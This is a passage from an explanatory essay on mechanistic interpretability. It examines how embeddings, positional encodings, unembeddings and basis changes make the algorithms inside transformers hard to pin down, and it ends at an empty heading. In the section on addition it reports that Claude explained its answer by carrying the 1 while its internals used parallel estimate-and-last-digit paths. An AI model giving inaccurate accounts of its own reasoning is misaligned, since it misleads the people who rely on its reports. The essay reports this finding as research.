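# How embeddings, positional encodings and output layers obscure the algorithms that transformers learn

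## What it means to find the algorithm inside a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text, and in most uses predicts what comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the steps the finished model follows to answer a question. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and whatever procedure the model follows is implicit in those weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the field as the study of a model's internal computations, meaning its weights and the intermediate values (activations) they produce,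 in relation to its behaviour.

Research on the algorithms inside transformers often ends in a short claim, such as that a network adds by carrying, or that one part of it copies a word from earlier in the text. Following one input through the whole network helps show what such a claim is based on.

### One input, one layer

Our example is a small transformer that should complete "3 + 4 =" with "7". Its vocabulary, the fixed list of symbols (tokens) it can read and write, contains the numbers 0 to 18, the plus sign and the equals sign. The equations below follow *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* by Phuong and Hutter (2022), but omit some constant offsets (biases) and a rescaling step (layer normalisation). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) also omits both, because the neighbouring weights can absorb nearly all of their effect.

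The input has four tokens. For the token $s_t$ at position $t$, the network looks up a vector in a learned table, the token embedding $W_E$, and adds a second vector $p_t$ that depends only on the position:

$$x_t = W_E[s_t] + p_t$$

The position vector is one form of positional encoding, which is any method that gives the network access to word order. From this point on, the network works with four vectors of perhaps 128 numbers each instead of symbols.

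Next comes attention, the step that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

At each position the head compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A function called the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses those weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, brings the average back to full width:

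$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The network adds $h_t$ to the vector already in place. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which is a pair of matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them, then processes each position on its own, and the network adds that output too:

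$$x'_t = x_t + h_t, \qquad x''_t = x'_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x'_t)$$

The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Finally, at the "=" sign, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last vector into one score (logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\ell = W_U\, x''_4, \qquad P(c) = \frac{\exp(\ell_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\ell_{c'})}$$

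If training went well, the model gives "7" the highest probability. Larger models repeat the attention and MLP steps many times (GPT-3 has 96 layers), run many attention heads in parallel, and add their outputs together. The core is the attention and MLP layers between the embedding and the unembedding.

In this set-up the four attention matrices matter only in pairs. Queries are used only in dot products with keys, and $q_t \cdot k_j = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so the single matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK product, determines which positions the head attends to. The head always multiplies values by $W_O$, so $W_O W_V$, the OV product, determines what it copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one records the attention weights in one run and freezes them in a second, the head becomes a purely linear operation. Suppose that in the example the QK product makes the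 "=" position put half its attention on "3" and half on "4". The head then adds $\tfrac12 W_O W_V (x_1 + x_3)$ to the stream at "=", and the MLP and unembedding must produce "7" from the result.

### The same sums by different steps

Those equations hold for every transformer of this shape, whatever it has learned. To say which algorithm one has learned, we need another kind of description, and the usual starting point is Marr's (1982) example of a supermarket cash register. Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, separated what the register computes (addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers) from how it does so (for example, using decimal digits and a rule for carrying), and both of these from the physical machine. A child with a pencil and an electronic till may follow the same procedure on very different hardware. For a transformer, the function is what the network computes,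 the algorithm is the steps by which it computes it, and the implementation is the weights and activations that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models in much the same way.

There is more than one way to add 36 and 59. The schoolbook procedure adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9 in 95. Another procedure makes a rough estimate of the total, say 93, and in parallel works out the last digit, 5. It then picks the number nearest to 93 that ends in 5, which is 95. This procedure also gives the right answer every time, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

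Claude appears to add numbers using parallel paths. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When asked how it had reached an answer of 95, the model described carrying the 1, so its explanation was not a guide to its method, at least in this case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds related parts in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It covers 10,000 sums and identifies one neuron that tracks the last digit of the answer and another that tracks the tens digit.

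Both procedures give the right answer to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and so would a stored table with 10,000 entries, so no set of questions and answers from that range can distinguish them. Mistakes can provide some evidence. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, probably because 30 is more common in text. A procedure that went through the letters one at a time would be unlikely to do so much better on 30. But this kind of evidence becomes scarcer as a model improves, and there is none if the model makes no mistakes.

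In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied transformers whose algorithms were known in advance. They hard-coded six ways to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network sorts or counts.

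The activations separated the networks that sort (sorters) from those that count (counters). Sun and Toneva used a score between 0 and 1 that is high when, up to a linear transformation, one network's activations resemble another's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. The score averaged 0.43 among sorters and 0.01 between sorters and counters. These networks came from hand-written programs, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a split.

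### Tools for looking inside

The most direct method is to read the weights. A single entry of $W_V$ is hard to interpret because it acts on coordinates that have no labels. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens. Each entry in the table $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ is the amount by which attending to one token raises the score of another. A second table, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, shows which tokens attend to which. In one-layer models without MLPs, the two tables can even reveal errors. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because the tables cannot represent the combination of all three tokens. But each table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the two tables don't fully describe a model with MLPs or more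 layers.

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the last digit of a sum, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses it" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support. A powerful probe can also compute the quantity itself. For example, if the activations contain 36 and 59, a flexible enough probe can learn to add them, whether or not the network ever does. Failure is just as hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

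Researchers find out what a network uses by interfering with it. In an ablation, they overwrite some of the activations with uninformative values, such as zeros or an average over many inputs, and check whether performance drops. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this to a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. Removing the components their explanation relied on reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the rest slightly improved performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats this kind of manipulation as the difference between causal claims and observed correlations. An ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence, because large transformers are often redundant and another component may do the same job.

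Activation swapping is a more specific test. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If the two-path account of 36 + 59 is right, replacing its last-digit activations with those from 12 + 41, which ends in 3, should change the answer to 93. Under the schoolbook account, there may be no such part to swap. Anthropic used a similar intervention on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state and uses it to find the capital. But to run such a test, researchers must first decide which activations count as "Texas", a translation they call an alignment map.

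Findings from these tools usually take the form of a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are components such as heads, MLP layers or directions in activation space, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. The standard example is two attention heads in successive layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, the first head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C now contains information about B. The second head, at the last B, attends to that position and predicts C. Few circuits are this clean, and by the survey's estimate a typical one accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

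That circuit came from a toy model, a small or stripped-down network that researchers can hope to study completely. Toy models usually have an artificial task, but Elhage and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary text. Their transformers had at most two layers and no MLPs, an omission the researchers call a major weakness. Toy models are attractive because researchers can check every weight, so disagreement about the algorithm is unlikely to come from a part of the network that nobody examined.

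### What the vectors stand for

Researchers can see every weight and still disagree about what a transformer computes, because all of these tools yield facts about vectors, and the researchers supply words like "adds" and "copies". Suppose that, in the network whose head averages the vectors for "3" and "4", the embedding places each number $n$ at $n \cdot u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction. Leaving aside the position vectors, which contribute the same amount for every pair of numbers, the average is $\tfrac12(3+4)\,u$, half the sum, so it is natural to say that the head adds. Now suppose a second network completes "3 × 4 =" with "12", and its embedding places $n$ at $(\log n)\,u$. With the same attention weights and the same OV product, the average is $\tfrac12(\log 3 + \log 4)\,u = \tfrac12 (\log 12)\,u$. This head multiplies as a slide rule does, by adding logarithms. The two networks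 have the same head and differ only in the token table and in how the later steps read the result.

Even "copying" is hard to define for an attention head. A head's input and output are usually different vectors, and whether they stand for the same token depends on $W_E$ for the input and $W_U$ for the output. These are separate tables, and there is no reason to expect one to undo the other. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying by measuring the share of positive eigenvalues in $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. (Roughly, a positive eigenvalue marks a group of tokens that raise their own scores.) By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. Yet they concede that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that carry over the gender, number or tense of a nearby word without copying the word itself.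 They kept the statistic as strong evidence of copying but said they had no settled definition of it.

The definition of a circuit raises the same doubt. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes a circuit as a part of a model that computes interpretable features from earlier interpretable features. He counts inputs and outputs as interpretable in themselves, adding "hopefully!" in brackets. This is reasonable for tokens, but it is an assumption for the vectors that represent them inside the network. The choice of parts is also open to question. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* suggests that if an attention head makes no sense, it may be because the analyst "chose the wrong decomposition".

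Marr placed the representation of the input and output on the same level as the algorithm because the choice of one often depends critically on the other. Carrying, for example, works with decimal digits but not with Roman numerals. A cash register's engineer chose its digits and so knows what they represent. In a transformer, training produces vectors without labels, and a researcher has to decide what they represent before calling any step addition or copying. If two interpretations of the vectors both fit, the same core can count as running two different algorithms.

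## How much of the computation can sit in the encoding of inputs and outputs

An encoding scheme is the rule that says which vector stands for which input, and which output vector stands for which answer. In a transformer, the token embedding and the positional encoding make up the input half, and the unembedding makes up the output half. Write $E$ for the step from tokens to vectors, $F$ for the core, and $D$ for the step from the core's last vector to an answer. For an input sequence $s$, the whole network computes

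$$f(s) = D(F(E(s)))$$

In an arithmetic task, everyone agrees on what the tokens mean, so anyone can check whether $f$ is addition. But the claim that the core adds is true or false only for a particular choice of $E$ and $D$. For example, the same attention head added under one embedding and multiplied, as a slide rule does, under another.

### One gate, two functions

Philosophers have long discussed this problem using much simpler machines. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The output voltage is high (1.0–1.5 V) when both inputs are high, and low (0.2–0.7 V) otherwise. If high means 1, the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the same gate computes OR:

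| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high = 1 | If high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The voltages in a circuit are physically fixed, but we choose which to label 0 and which to label 1. Some gates, such as NOT, compute the same function after the labels are swapped. However, only $2^{2^{n-1}}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions of $n$ binary inputs are unchanged by the swap. That is one in four for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five, so larger circuits do not remove the ambiguity.

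One reply, from Dewhurst (2018) in *Individuation Without Representation*, is to identify a computation by the system's physical properties, regardless of what its states represent. Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate running on 0–10 V and another running on 50–100 V would then compute different functions. Dewhurst's reply would also be awkward for transformers, because two networks that follow the same steps with different vectors would never count as running the same algorithm.

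In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that whether a gate computes OR or AND depends on what its voltages represent. He imagines a gate between two pressure sensors and a robot arm. In one set-up OR explains when the arm moves, and in another AND does. The gate is identical in both, so the difference must come from outside it. Frances Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the outside facts are ordinary causal ones about which voltages arrive and what the arm does as a result. Once those are specified, she sees nothing indeterminate left. In *The Determinacy of Computation*, Curtis-Trudel (2022) accepts that the answer is relative to a labelling scheme, but holds that a system has a unique computational identity once that scheme is fixed.

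For transformers, Egan and Curtis-Trudel seem to have the more useful answers, because the network includes the surroundings that the isolated gate lacks, and researchers can inspect its embedding and unembedding. Fresco and colleagues recommend this sort of inspection for brains too, and cite a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects. Part of the cell sums two signals related to the object's size and speed. Experiments by the neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and others indicated that earlier parts of the cell compress the signals roughly logarithmically and a later part exponentiates the sum, so the cell as a whole multiplies. The summing part on its own could still count as either adding or multiplying.

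In a network that does sums, the earlier and later parts may need labels as well, but this chain of labels ends at the tokens. The token "7" means seven because the people who set the task use it that way.

### An adder that multiplies

The locust's trick also works exactly, with whole numbers. Take a core that adds modulo 6, meaning that it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 6. To make it multiply modulo 7, list the powers of 3 modulo 7:

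| Exponent $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3^k$ modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Each number from 1 to 6 appears exactly once, so each has its own exponent, called its discrete logarithm. Since $3^i \times 3^j = 3^{i+j}$ and $3^6$ is 1 modulo 7, multiplying two numbers modulo 7 amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6.

The embedding can replace each number with its exponent, and the unembedding can reverse the replacement. For 2 × 6, the embedding sends 2 to 2 and 6 to 3, and the core adds these exponents to get 5. The unembedding turns exponent 5 into the number 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. For 4 × 5, the exponents are 4 and 5. Their sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and $3^3$ leaves 6, the same remainder as 20 when divided by 7.

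As a whole, this network multiplies in three steps. It looks up the logarithms of the inputs, adds them, and looks up the number whose logarithm is the sum. The core carries out only the addition, as it would in a network that adds. So "it adds" and "it multiplies" don't conflict as long as we say which part of the network we mean, but describing the core without the encoding can be misleading.

The core still limits what such a network can do. If both tables are one-to-one, no encoding will make the modulo-6 adder compute the larger of two numbers. Adding different numbers to the same number always gives different results, but the larger of 6 and 1 and the larger of 6 and 2 are both 6.

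A more generous encoding removes that limit. Suppose the core does ordinary addition and each number $n$ from 1 to 6 is encoded as $2^n$. Each of the 21 unordered pairs, including pairs of equal numbers, then has a different sum. An output table that stores an answer for each sum can therefore make the model multiply, find the maximum or compute any other function that ignores the order of its two inputs, even though the core still only adds.

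Logarithmic encoding also appears in trained networks. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, showed mathematically that reordering numbers by their logarithms turns modular multiplication into modular addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, then found the same reordering in a one-layer transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had looked for repeating waves in the embeddings of such networks, because networks that add modulo 113 represent numbers with a handful of waves. They found some of every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm.

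When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms and repeated the analysis, four frequencies stood out. On a scale where 0 means that all frequencies are equally strong and values near 1 mean that a few dominate, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.58. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 496 responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none under the ordinary ordering. The pattern appeared for ten different primes, though only in about 80% of training runs with the prime 113. This evidence comes from the structure of the weights and activations, not from interventions, but it would be a strange coincidence if the network had this structure and did not use it.

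### Training only the two ends

In Nguyen's network, training changed both the core and the tables. To find out how much training the tables alone can do, Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the core of a randomly initialized two-layer transformer and trained only the token embedding, the positional encoding (here a learned table) and the unembedding. With vectors of 1024 numbers (width 1024), the frozen core had about 25 million weights, while the trainable tables had only about 90,000 on one task.

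They used four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers modulo a fixed prime. The network trained on 95% of all pairs, and the rest served as the test.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then give the value that followed a particular marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, written digit by digit in reverse.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

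The table gives median test accuracy over ten random starts:

| Task | Random core, width 1024 | Random core, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

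A wide random core was enough for every task. An LSTM, an older type of sequence model, reached only 53.0% on decimal addition even with all its weights trained. Parenthesis balancing is the weakest evidence of the four tasks, because a transformer whose attention Zhong and Andreas had replaced with a plain running sum still scored 97.3% on it, compared with 17.7% on the haystack task and 26.4% on decimal addition.

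They next trained only some of the tables, again at width 1024:

| Task | Token table and unembedding only | Token and position tables only | Unembedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 100.0% | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| Modular addition, unseen pairs | 100.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 98.5% | 100.0% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 48.5% | 100.0% | 27.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% |

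Training the unembedding alone did badly, so the useful results could not simply be read off the random core's output. The input encoding matters more. On three tasks, training it was enough to reach 100% even with a random, frozen unembedding, so the output table cannot have contained the answers. Modular addition required training both the input encoding and the unembedding. With only one of them trained, the network memorised part of the training set and did not generalise to new pairs.

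Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to "subspace selection". A 1024-dimensional random core does many things in different directions. Training finds embeddings that keep the activations within a few directions where the core already does something useful. In the modular addition network, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42.0% in a fully trained network. The ten most variable neurons accounted for under 4%, so the useful part is not a small group of neurons.

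The measurements are less clear-cut on other tasks. On the haystack task, the fully trained network was more concentrated than the random one (83.5% against 30.0% after the first layer). An imitation experiment gives better support. The random-core networks had to copy the behaviour of small transformers of various widths, and their error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Only computations that fit into a few dimensions are easy to find in a random core. All four tasks can be solved with such computations; modular addition, for instance, needs at most six dimensions.

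Random-core networks were much worse at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random answer to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained networks of width 128 to memorise them. The fully trained network learned 80.5% of the answers, or 2.88 bits per trainable parameter. The random-core network learned 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. Random-core networks also did poorly on language. On simple children's stories, one of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters did roughly as well as a fully trained model of width 32 with 0.7 million.

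### How far the result extends

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) repeated the decimal addition experiment with more layers in the random core. Accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. They attribute the drop to the random layers, each of which makes the vectors for different tokens more alike, until the vectors are hard to tell apart.

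Dong and colleagues also froze smaller parts of the network. When they froze only the query and key matrices, so that the QK product stayed random, the network still reached 97.0% accuracy on a retrieval task similar to the haystack task. When they replaced attention with a fixed random mixing of positions, accuracy fell to 11.2%. With a random QK product, the attention pattern still depends on the input, so the rest of the network can learn vectors that make a head attend to the right position, which it can't do when the pattern is fixed.

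In theory, the embedding can hold almost all of the computation. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that, for transformers made only of attention layers, a wide enough random core can with probability 1 reproduce any smaller transformer with the same number of layers and heads. Only the embedding has to change, and the match is exact for every input. The embedding works like a program, containing the smaller transformer's weights arranged so that the fixed core applies them in the right order.

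"Wide enough" is a demanding condition. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, information can take $H^L$ different routes through the network, and in this construction each route needs its own room in the vectors. For $H > 1$, the sufficient width is

$$m = \frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d + H^L d_{\text{in}}$$

where $d$ is the size of each head and $d_{\text{in}}$ is the width of the transformer to be reproduced. Three layers of two heads, with $d = 28$ and $d_{\text{in}} = 30$, need a width of 1024. With twelve layers of twelve heads, $H^L$ alone is about 9 trillion. Liu and colleagues also show that any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, which is still about 3 million in that case.

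The theorem also doesn't fully explain why the experiments work. When Liu and colleagues trained the tables around random attention-only cores, accuracy on a family of look-up tasks was only 29–35%, where guessing gives 20%, so training often failed to find the embeddings that the theorem guarantees. Adding layer normalisation and residual connections raised accuracy to 86–96%, but the theorem doesn't cover this design because layer normalisation breaks the proof.

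The program can even be entirely in the prompt rather than in the embedding and decoding tables. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that when the whole network is random, including its embedding and decoding, a suitable prompt can make it reproduce a standard statistical estimator. This estimator predicts a new value by averaging known examples, giving closer examples more weight.

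### Was the algorithm already in the random core?

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Training changed only the tables at the two ends.
2. The input tables handle each token separately, and the unembedding only reads the final vector, so neither can combine two input tokens.
3. The network gives correct answers for combinations it has never seen, so some part of it combines tokens in a systematic way.
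4. That part must be the core, which is the same as it was before training.
5. Therefore the core could already carry out the algorithm, and training only found the vectors that put it to use.

The first four steps look sound to me as an account of where the combining happens. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model could not store a list of answers for decimal addition. The weak point is the phrase "already carry out the algorithm" in the conclusion. The core would have done the same thing to the same vectors before training, but nothing made those vectors stand for numbers. Zhong and Andreas allow for this with an important qualification, "up to a choice of encoding scheme". By the theorem of Liu and colleagues, a wide enough random core contains every smaller transformer of its type in this sense, including those that give wrong answers, much as a blank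 computer "contains" every program that fits in its memory.

The rival claim is that the encoding supplies the algorithm:

1. The same random core can perform many different tasks.
2. Between a network that adds and one that looks up values, only the tables differ.
3. Whatever makes the difference between running one algorithm and running another supplies the algorithm.
4. Therefore the tables supply it.

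The theorem supports the first two premises, at least for very wide cores. The third is more doubtful. A program determines whether a computer plays chess or does accounts, but the processor still has to execute that program, and most arrangements of transistors couldn't execute it.

At width 16, accuracy on modular addition was 1.3% with a random core and 97.2% with a trained one, which counts against simple versions of both claims. If addition were a general feature of random cores, narrow ones should manage it at least roughly, and if the tables did all the computation, a random core should do about as well as a trained one. Sixteen numbers per token are evidently enough when the core is suitable. Subspace selection fits both results, since a wide core offers many more random operations to choose from. The comparison is imperfect because narrowing the network also makes the tables 64 times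 smaller.

The memorisation results show that tables around a random core store arbitrary answers poorly, which counts against the idea that the tables simply contain the solutions. But a good encoding may need very little storage. Putting 112 numbers in logarithmic order takes about 600 bits, and the random-core network in the memorisation test stored over 100,000 bits. So the tables have ample room for the ordering that makes modular multiplication easy.

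In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) transplanted parts of networks that had learned $a + b$ modulo 113 into new networks that had to learn $2a + b$, then trained all the parts. None of 12 networks reached 90% accuracy within 30,000 steps with only the old core, and 2 did with nothing transplanted. All 12 did with only the old embedding, after about 4,200 steps on average. Adding the old core to the old embedding cut this to about 1,350 steps. The trained core therefore helped, but only alongside the embedding it had trained with. These experiments measure which parts speed up learning, and those may not be the parts that contain the algorithm.

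*Let Me Grok for You* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in a simpler kind of network. The network learned modular addition steadily when numbers were encoded as waves from the start, but with an encoding that carried no information about the numbers, it first memorised the training pairs and generalised only after a long delay.

Transformers can also learn when the embeddings are fixed and the core is trained. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) tested this in language models, using frozen token embeddings based on the visual shapes of characters. The models scored higher on a test of general knowledge and reasoning than otherwise identical models with trainable embeddings. So a transformer does not need meaningful embeddings, just as it does not always need a trained core. I think the core performs the steps that combine tokens, the encoding determines what those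 steps compute, and training can put much of the task-specific knowledge in either one.

### When an encoding does too much

If the same core can add or multiply depending on the encoding, a claim about the core's algorithm needs some limit on how much computation the encoding can do. There is no agreed limit, but a few checks can identify the worst cases.

The simplest test is to compare the size of the encoding with the size of the task. A logarithm table for multiplication modulo 113 has 112 entries and covers all 12,544 pairs of nonzero inputs. The output table for the powers-of-two adder has one entry for every unordered pair, so it stores every answer. If an encoding must grow with the number of input combinations, and not just with the number of tokens, it is probably doing the computation attributed to the core.

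Even a small embedding table can store results that are hard to compute. For large primes, finding a discrete logarithm takes far more computation than multiplying, so a network that "multiplies by adding logarithms" handles the difficult part of the problem in its embedding. Calling the core a multiplier would overstate what it computes. This hardly matters in practice for a prime like 113, since training can learn the whole table, but it does matter for claims about how the method would scale.

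It also helps to try the same encoding procedure on a random core, which should fail. If freshly trained tables work as well around a random core as around a trained one, their success is no evidence that training put the algorithm in the core. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that a trained core did better. With frozen layers from Google's Gemma 4 31B, error on a copying task was 0.18, against 0.28 and 0.31 for two frozen random cores. For addition it was 0.21 against 0.38, and on a third task the random cores' training loss stayed at the level of guessing. The same control is useful when researchers fit an alignment map, since they choose the map themselves.

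Finally, a result is stronger evidence if the researcher fixed the encoding before looking for the algorithm. There are $112!$ ways to order 112 numbers, and a long enough search through them would probably make some unrelated network look orderly. Nguyen did not search, because the mathematics of multiplication determines the logarithmic order in advance, up to the choice of which number's powers to use, and that choice only renames the frequencies. The four sharp peaks are therefore much better evidence than they would be if Nguyen had tried thousands of orderings and kept the best.

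## Why single weight matrices have no fixed meaning: changes of basis and output projections

Replacing one embedding with another can turn an adder into a multiplier, but a change of basis leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. A change of basis rewrites some of the internal vectors in new coordinates and adjusts the weights on either side to compensate. The individual matrices can then look nothing like the originals, which makes it hard to say what any one of them does.

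### Queries, keys and values

An attention head uses its queries and keys only to take dot products between them. Pick any invertible matrix $R$, multiply every query by $R$, and multiply every key by the inverse transpose of $R$. The two changes cancel:

$$(Rq)\cdot(R^{-\top}k) = q^\top R^\top R^{-\top} k = q\cdot k$$

For example, the query $(1,2)$ and the key $(3,1)$ have the dot product $3+2=5$. Let $R = \mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$. Multiplying the query by $R$ gives $(2,1)$, and multiplying the key by $R^{-1}$ gives $(1.5,2)$, so the dot product is still $3+2=5$. But the angles between keys change. The keys $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ are at right angles, while their new versions, $(1.5,2)$ and $(-0.5,6)$, are only about 42° apart.

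To build this change into the network, replace $W_Q$ with $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $R^{-\top}W_K$. The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. The attention weights $a_{t,j}$ are just numbers, so any invertible matrix $S$ passes straight through the weighted average, and $W_O$ can undo it:

$$W_O S^{-1}\sum_{j} a_{t,j}\, S v_j = W_O\sum_{j} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

In a head of size 128, $R$ and $S$ have 16,384 entries each, and almost any choice of them will do.

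Training does little to narrow the choice of $R$, because the loss also depends only on the QK product, as *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) points out. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours some choices of $R$ over others. But it penalises two choices equally if they differ by a rotation, because rotating the queries and keys doesn't change the overall size of the weights.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that reordering the heads and applying some $R$ and $S$ to each head are the only ways to change an attention layer's weights that leave its output the same for every input. The theorem assumes that every matrix has full rank and that no two heads share a QK product, which is true of all but a negligible set of weights. It still holds when position vectors are added to the input, as in the "3 + 4 =" example.

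Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, used this freedom to hide identification codes in copies of Meta's LLaMA models. They reordered heads and neurons, rescaled the normalisation layers, and rotated queries and keys. If a 32-layer model has two reorderings per layer, with 16 options for each, the owner can make about $10^{77}$ copies that behave alike but have different weights. The scheme's main weakness is that a thief who knows the method can use the same freedom to scramble the code without harming the model.

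### Rotating the residual stream

Another change affects the whole network at once. In a transformer without normalisation, we can replace every vector $x$ in the residual stream with $Bx$, where $B$ is any invertible matrix. The token and position vectors become $BW_E$ and $Bp_t$. The matrices that write to the stream, $W_O$ and $W_2$, gain a factor of $B$ on the left, and those that read from it ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_1$ and $W_U$) gain a factor of $B^{-1}$ on the right. Additions to the stream still work because $B(x+h) = Bx + Bh$, and the $B^{-1}$ in the unembedding cancels the final $B$, so the output stays the same.

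Normalisation limits the choice of $B$. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that only its direction remains. The weights can absorb $B$ only if $B$ changes all lengths by the same factor, so it must be a rotation or reflection, with or without a uniform rescaling. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on the fact that rotating before RMSNorm has the same effect as rotating after it. In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which makes the order matter, so *QuaRot* (2024) first moves those scales into the neighbouring weight matrices.

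The older LayerNorm is more restrictive because it subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For example, subtracting the average from $(1,1)$ leaves $(0,0)$. Rotating the vector by 45° gives $(0,\sqrt2)$, and the same step then leaves roughly $(-0.7, 0.7)$. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gets around this restriction by rewriting LayerNorm as a subtraction followed by RMSNorm and absorbing the subtraction into the neighbouring linear layers. The rewritten network computes the same function and allows every rotation. So even in a LayerNorm model, it would be unwise to attach much meaning to single coordinates of the residual stream.

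### Where the freedom stops

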